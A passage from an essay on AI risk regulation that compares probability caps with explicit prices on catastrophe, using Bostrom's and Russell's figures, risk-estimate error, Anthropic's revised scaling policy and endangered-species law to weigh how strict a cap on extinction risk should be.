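Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the danger to pass. Richer people value extra consumption less, so they will give up more of it for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall.

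Two of the paper's caveats to this argument matter a lot for a cap on AI. The first is that speeding up helps reliably only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In the paper's example, safeguards improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. AI safety research might be like those safeguards if it needs years of work that faster AI development doesn't shorten.

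Their simplest model also leaves out risks that come from introducing a technology, and the risk of launching advanced AI is mainly of this kind. Launching earlier doesn't change that risk if a launch is equally dangerous whenever it happens, and increases it if launching becomes safer with time. So their argument is a reason to worry about b, the danger of waiting, but it doesn't show that b outweighs the safety gained by delaying the launch.

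A cap on AI needn't slow everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the overall pace of research would. A country that did this during the delay would lower b and lose less from its own cap.

The delay could also go wrong, and Bostrom lists many ways this might happen. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Computing hardware could keep improving during a pause, making progress afterward sudden and hard to control. A temporary pause could become a permanent ban. If each year of waiting carried a 1% chance of a permanent ban, the total implied loss for a 0.1% cap would rise from 170,000 life-years per person to roughly 230,000, counting only the benefits to people then alive.

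How likely these problems are depends on who enforces the delay. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months at most, and the cap in the first example required a 23-year delay. Only governments acting together could sustain a delay that long, and Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced international ban is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent.

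## What an extreme price shows about a cap

Russell's cap of one in 100 million, combined with Bostrom's figures for the launch-or-never choice, implies a total loss from extinction of 136 billion life-years per person. At $250,000 per life-year, that is $34 quadrillion for each person alive. Hardly anyone would defend this price if a government put it in a regulation. A critic could argue that the government should therefore loosen the cap until people would accept the price it implies, or drop the cap and state a price openly.

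### Why an extreme price looks like a mistake

The critic's best argument is that a cap with an extreme price may make humanity less safe. Suppose the government loosens Russell's cap by another one in 100 million, and this allows AI worth $3 billion. It could tax away the gain and spend it on reducing a different risk. Chevalier estimated that about $3 billion of asteroid defense cut the risk of a disaster over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points, which is 1,200 times the risk added by loosening the cap. Most of the disasters she counted are much smaller than extinction, and the next $3 billion would probably achieve less. But even if only 1% of the reduction applied to extinction, that would still be 12 times the added risk.

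A government that keeps the strict cap on AI risk but neglects asteroids is reducing risk where doing so requires the greatest sacrifice. Exaggerated forecasts about AI don't explain the extreme price, because the cap would still imply a loss of 136 million life-years per person if the true benefits were a thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

Some supporters of strict caps deny that the price measures anything. Others accept it as a measure but think the price is lower than it looks or worth paying.

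### A duty not to impose risk

A surgeon who refuses to kill one patient to give organs to five others refuses because she thinks she has no right to kill the patient, not because she values that patient above five people. She would also refuse if the organs could save six people, or 60. A price calculated from her refusals would rise with every extra person she could have saved, but it wouldn't measure how much she values anybody.

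A supporter of a cap can likewise argue that nobody may expose other people to a risk of death from AI without their agreement, and that the shadow price merely reflects the size of AI's potential benefits. Russell seems to hold a similar view. He said at a summit in New Delhi that governments which let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" are guilty of a "total dereliction of duty" (Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Häggström's demand for majority consent has a similar basis.

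But people impose small risks on each other all the time without asking permission, as drivers do on pedestrians. A duty never to impose such risks would rule out driving and require a cap of zero on AI risk. Anyone who sets the cap at one in 100 million has already allowed some risk without consent and needs another reason for choosing that number.

Refusing AI may also lead to deaths, and the people who would die haven't agreed to that either. About two people die every second. If a successful launch would quickly prevent most deaths, as Bostrom assumes, a delay of less than a minute would result in about 80 deaths, as many as a one-in-100-million risk of extinction does in expectation.

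Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and this can justify some extra caution. We can work out how much worse it would have to be. With Bostrom's figures, a launch takes 40 years of life from each person with probability p and adds 1,360 years with probability 1 − p. If a year taken counts w times as much as a year not given, the two sides balance when

w × p × 40 = (1 − p) × 1,360.

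For a 1% cap, w is about 3,400, and for Russell's cap it is 3.4 billion. Someone could believe that killing is ten or even a thousand times worse than letting die, but a factor of billions amounts to an absolute ban on killing, and such a ban is inconsistent with a cap above zero.

A duty based on consent would also lapse once people consented. If two thirds of humanity voted to accept a 5% risk, Häggström's condition would arguably be met, although the other third and small children would not have agreed. A 1% cap would still forbid the launch. So the duty supports holding a vote at least as much as it supports setting a numerical cap.

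The duty is most convincing when a company keeps the profits while everybody shares the danger, as in the case Russell describes. It is weaker when the people at risk would also gain the most, as many old and sick people might. Its strength also depends on how certain the benefits are, because refusing AI causes no extra deaths if the AI would not have saved anyone. The duty can therefore still apply when refusing AI means that more people die, but only as a reason to demand much better odds than break-even, and it doesn't explain why the limit should be one in 100 million.

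### When the risk estimate may be wrong

A cap applies to someone's estimate of the risk, and the estimate may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If a is the assessed risk, q is the chance that the argument is flawed and r is the chance of catastrophe if it is, then

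actual risk = (1 − q)a + qr.

In the paper's example, the reported risk is one in a billion. If q and r are both one in a thousand, the actual risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher.

Their main example is particle colliders. A safety study for a collider on Long Island put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case, which had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety even though people can only observe a planet that has survived. They corrected the estimate and still found a risk below one in a trillion, so a flawed safety argument doesn't always mean the danger is real.

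Some physicists have given even smaller estimates. One spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a low estimate isn't robust, because an error in the estimate is far more likely than the disaster.

Now suppose an AI developer reports a risk of one in a million. Safety assessment for AI is much younger than physics, so let the chance of a flaw be 1% and the risk in that case 10%. The actual risk is

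0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The table shows what this does to the total implied loss in the launch-or-never choice, if people refuse any launch with a risk above the assessed figure.

| Assessed risk | Actual risk | Total implied loss at face value, in life-years per person | Total implied loss after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09% | 136,000 | 125,000 |
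| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.36 million | 680,000 |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 1.36 billion | 1.36 million |
| One in 100 million | 0.1% | 136 billion | 1.36 million |

This strengthens the case for strict caps a lot, because much of the extreme price came from taking a tiny risk estimate literally. The price of refusing a launch with an assessed risk of one in a million falls about a thousandfold, and the price for Russell's number falls 100,000-fold.

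But the same correction weakens the case for a strict cap. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance of a flawed assessment, which a tighter cap doesn't reduce. Moving the cap from one in a million to one in 100 million lowers the actual risk only from 0.1001% to 0.1000%.

The shadow price of that extra tightening hardly changes either. It rises by about 1%, because each unit cut from the assessed risk cuts the actual risk by 0.99 units. For the company that deploys AI in a fraction of its uses, the shadow price at a cap of one in a million rises from 158,000 to 160,000. Unreliable estimates can justify refusing to launch, but they can't justify accepting a shadow price of 160,000 for the last reduction in assessed risk.

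A second assessment would be a better use of the money. Ord and colleagues note that using independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them fail at once. If a second assessment also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the two fail independently, both are wrong only 0.01% of the time. The actual risk then drops from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. That reduction is about a thousand times larger than the one from tightening the cap from one in a million to zero. But two assessments of an AI system might easily share a flaw, since they would probably use similar tests and similar assumptions about how the system works.

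If Russell's cap is taken literally, as a limit on the actual risk rather than the assessed one, it would be a ban. With r at 10%, the chance of a flawed assessment would have to be below one in ten million, and even the proof of safety that Russell wants might not achieve this. Ord and colleagues separate errors of calculation from errors in the model of a system and in the underlying theory. A computer can check the calculations in a proof, but people still have to decide whether the proof describes the real system.

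One possible objection is that this argument would also apply to harmless acts, since any of them could in theory destroy the world if our understanding of physics is wrong. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil is no more likely to do this than not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel for advanced AI, where people can describe how a launch might kill everyone. But people can also describe how humanity might die while waiting, and the estimates of those risks may be just as flawed.

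The correction matters only for very low estimates. On the same assumptions, a developer that reports a 5% risk has an actual risk of 5.05%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. It adds that decision makers have to use imprecise estimates whenever doing nothing is just one option among others. At present, the correction mostly affects how people should interpret a developer's claim that it has met a strict cap.

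### Whether a cap is harder to bend than a price

If a regulator puts a price on catastrophe, a company that wants to launch a dangerous system can argue that the benefits are larger than the regulator thinks or that the price is too high. Under a cap, it can argue only about the risk. A supporter of caps could admit that a well-chosen price would be better in theory, yet prefer a cap because officials under commercial pressure wouldn't keep the price where it should be.

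American climate policy shows how far an official price can move. The social cost of carbon is the government's estimate of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. According to the reporter Lisa Friedman, it was $42 under Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden. In May 2025, a White House memo ended the policy of using a uniform estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* explains that the first Trump administration counted only damage within the US and included estimates with a 7% discount rate. It then used the lower values to help repeal or revise earlier rules.

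In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particle and ozone pollution, saying its past analyses had given the public "false precision and confidence" (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). The agency's head said it would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, called a value of zero for expected lives saved "unprecedented" (Planet Detroit). Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* responds that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty.

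Companies also relax fixed limits. The best-known example in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which used capability thresholds instead of a probability. The company had said it would pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold. On February 24, 2026, it dropped that commitment. Its main reason, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that less careful competitors would take the lead if it slowed down alone. A board member quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying" the company "to the mast," as Ulysses had his sailors tie him so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens.

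Anthropic (2026) says the old thresholds led it to build better safeguards, including filters that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the full set in May 2025 and has kept it in place. It could manage these safeguards, but thought the requirements at higher levels might be impossible to meet without cooperation from other companies and governments. So the company kept its commitment while the price was low and abandoned it before the price became extreme. This is only one case, but it suggests that people are least likely to keep the caps with the highest prices.

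Companies can also weaken a limit through the way they measure risk. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic says it added the safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and stronger models were out by the time slower laboratory studies finished. A developer under pressure could similarly lower its estimate of extinction risk without changing the cap.

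Some limits can be relaxed. A footnote in Anthropic's old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has a comparable provision, though OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly admit the adjustment.

Nobody seems to have compared a cap and a price under the same pressure, but a handful of cases suggest that enforcement matters more than whether the rule is a cap or a price. The EPA quietly considered costs under a law that prohibited this, and changed its behavior only after a court intervened. Anthropic rewrote its own policy without any court to enforce the original.

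Even if caps hold better, this reply justifies only limited extra strictness. A regulator who wants the real risk to stay below 0.1% and expects developers to understate it tenfold could set the cap at 0.01%. An outsider would then calculate a price ten times higher than the regulator's own. For this to explain Russell's number, someone who wanted a 0.1% limit would have to expect developers to understate the risk by a factor of 100,000.

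### The safe minimum standard

Some economists who study endangered species accept that protection can cost too much, but still want it to be the default. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a "safe minimum standard" for natural resources such as species, soil and water. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, describe the standard as keeping a species out of the "critical zone," where so few members or so little habitat remain that its survival is in doubt. In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, Bishop (1978) added that society should avoid extinction unless the social costs are "unacceptably large," a condition that most later work uses.

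Bishop and Scott call this a "soft constraint" and consider it useful for finding the "price tag" of protection. They would therefore want to know a cap's shadow price, and an extreme one would be a reason to reconsider that case, not to abandon the rule. They cite the economists Randall and Farmer, who want an "extraordinary decision process" before anyone relaxes the standard. Giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under the standard a ten-cent gain would be too small to start a discussion about relaxing it.

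For AI, the equivalent rule would be to obey the cap unless doing so means forgoing more than a set amount of benefit. In the launch-or-never choice, the total implied loss is the forgone benefit divided by the cap, so a limit on the forgone benefit also limits the price. If people will give up at most ten life-years each, a 0.1% cap implies a total loss of at most 10,000 life-years per person. Under Russell's cap, the same limit allows a loss of up to a billion life-years per person, so a modest limit on the forgone benefit can still permit an extreme price.

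The safe minimum standard has a weak theoretical basis. Economists first defended it with game theory, by treating nature as an opponent and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, showed that two equally plausible games give opposite answers, one favoring preservation and the other extinction. Worst-case reasoning has a similar problem with AI. If humanity could die out whether or not it launches AI, the worst case is equally bad either way, so this reasoning gives no basis for choosing between them.

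Bishop and Scott rely instead on fairness to future generations and on their view that people facing the loss of species don't know all the possible outcomes, let alone the probabilities. That describes AI risk well too, but it fits badly with a rule that requires a probability to two decimal places. An AI version of the standard might work better with a physical limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power.

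### Who decides what is unacceptable?

Bishop says that the level at which costs become excessive is a matter of distribution between generations. But the people who set that level all belong to one generation, and later generations have no vote. With AI, the old and the sick also have more to lose from waiting than the young, so any group that sets the level will have a stake in it.

The US Endangered Species Act, for example, forbids federal agencies from putting listed species in jeopardy, and it originally made no exception for cost. After protection of the snail darter, a small fish, delayed a dam in Tennessee, Congress created a committee that could grant exemptions. It consists of six heads of federal agencies and a representative of each affected state. According to *The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act* (2011), at least five members must agree that the project has no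 reasonable alternative, that its benefits "clearly outweigh" those of options that would protect the species, and that it is in the public interest.

On March 31, 2026, the committee exempted all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico covered by the federal offshore program, without applying that test. The law also requires an exemption if the Secretary of Defense (now called the Secretary of War) finds it necessary for national security, and the Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded that its usual standards don't apply in such a case. PBS's *Trump’s Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling* reports that only about 50 Rice's whales, one of the species in the Gulf, remain.

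The Secretary acknowledged that no shutdown was under way but said it was necessary to remove the threat that lawsuits might cause one, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*. Under the order, existing protective measures will continue, though the Harvard program finds it unclear how anyone would enforce them. Environmental groups have sued over the exemption. In June, a judge dismissed a separate suit challenging the government's 2025 analysis of the drilling because the exemption had made the suit moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*).

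One official's finding thus replaced a careful weighing of costs and benefits. The same could happen very quickly to a cap on AI, because governments already see AI as a matter of national security and can always point to a rival that might get ahead. A published limit, set before anyone knows which launch it will affect, would be harder to change to suit a particular company or minister. But somebody would also have to write down how much human survival is worth, which many supporters of caps hoped to avoid.

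### Three rules as the benefits of AI grow

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how good AI becomes. Take the worked example again, in which a company can deploy AI in any fraction x of its uses. The benefit is now 100k√x, where k starts at 1 and rises as the AI improves, and the chance of catastrophe is still 0.1x. The company follows one of three rules:

- a cap of 0.1%;
- a fixed price of 5,000 on catastrophe;
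- the same cap with a price ceiling of 20,000, so that if the cap's shadow price would go above 20,000, the company ignores the cap and treats a catastrophe as costing 20,000.

Under the cap, the shadow price is 5,000k. Under a fixed price of λ, the company chooses x = (500k/λ)², up to full deployment.

| Benefits (k) | Shadow price of the cap | Risk under the cap | Risk under the fixed price | Risk under the cap with a ceiling |
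|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 200,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |

The cap keeps the risk at 0.1% forever, but the company gives up more and more as the possible benefits grow. At k = 10, it gets a benefit of 100 out of a possible 1,000. With the ceiling it gets 250, at six times the risk. A fixed price lets the risk rise as soon as the benefits grow, while the ceiling keeps the cap in place until they have quadrupled. After that, the ceiling works like a higher fixed price, so if the benefits keep growing, the company eventually accepts the full 10% risk under either rule. The ceiling also brings back the abandonment problem, in which bad news about safety can make a company speed up.

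Whether a cap or a fixed price is the right rule depends partly on whether extinction becomes a greater loss as AI improves. If it does, because extinction would also destroy the good that better AI could have done, the price should rise in proportion to the benefits. A price of 5,000k leads the company to deploy in 1% of uses at every level of k, exactly as the cap does. A shadow price that doubles when the benefits double is then not a flaw in the cap, though its starting level still has to be defensible. If most of the loss from extinction is a future that humanity would have with or without AI, the loss stays roughly constant, and a fixed price makes more sense.

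A ceiling also gives companies a reason to overstate the benefits of their systems, which would gain them nothing under a plain cap. A company whose true k is 4 could claim a k of 10 and get permission for six times as much risk.

The ceiling matters even more when the only options are to launch or not. Suppose the cap is 1%, the launch carries a 5% risk, and people set the ceiling at a total loss of 20,000 life-years per person. They should then launch if AI would add more than 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 years to the average life. Bostrom's figure is 1,360, so they should launch at five times the permitted risk. Many supporters of the cap would say they wanted it to prevent exactly this kind of launch.

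They could add an outer limit of, say, 2% that no benefit can override. This would block the 5% launch and still leave room to relax the 1% cap. But the outer limit would have its own shadow price. With Bostrom's figures, it implies a total loss of 68,000 life-years per person, half as much as the 1% cap implies, and this figure would rise without limit as the benefits of AI grew.
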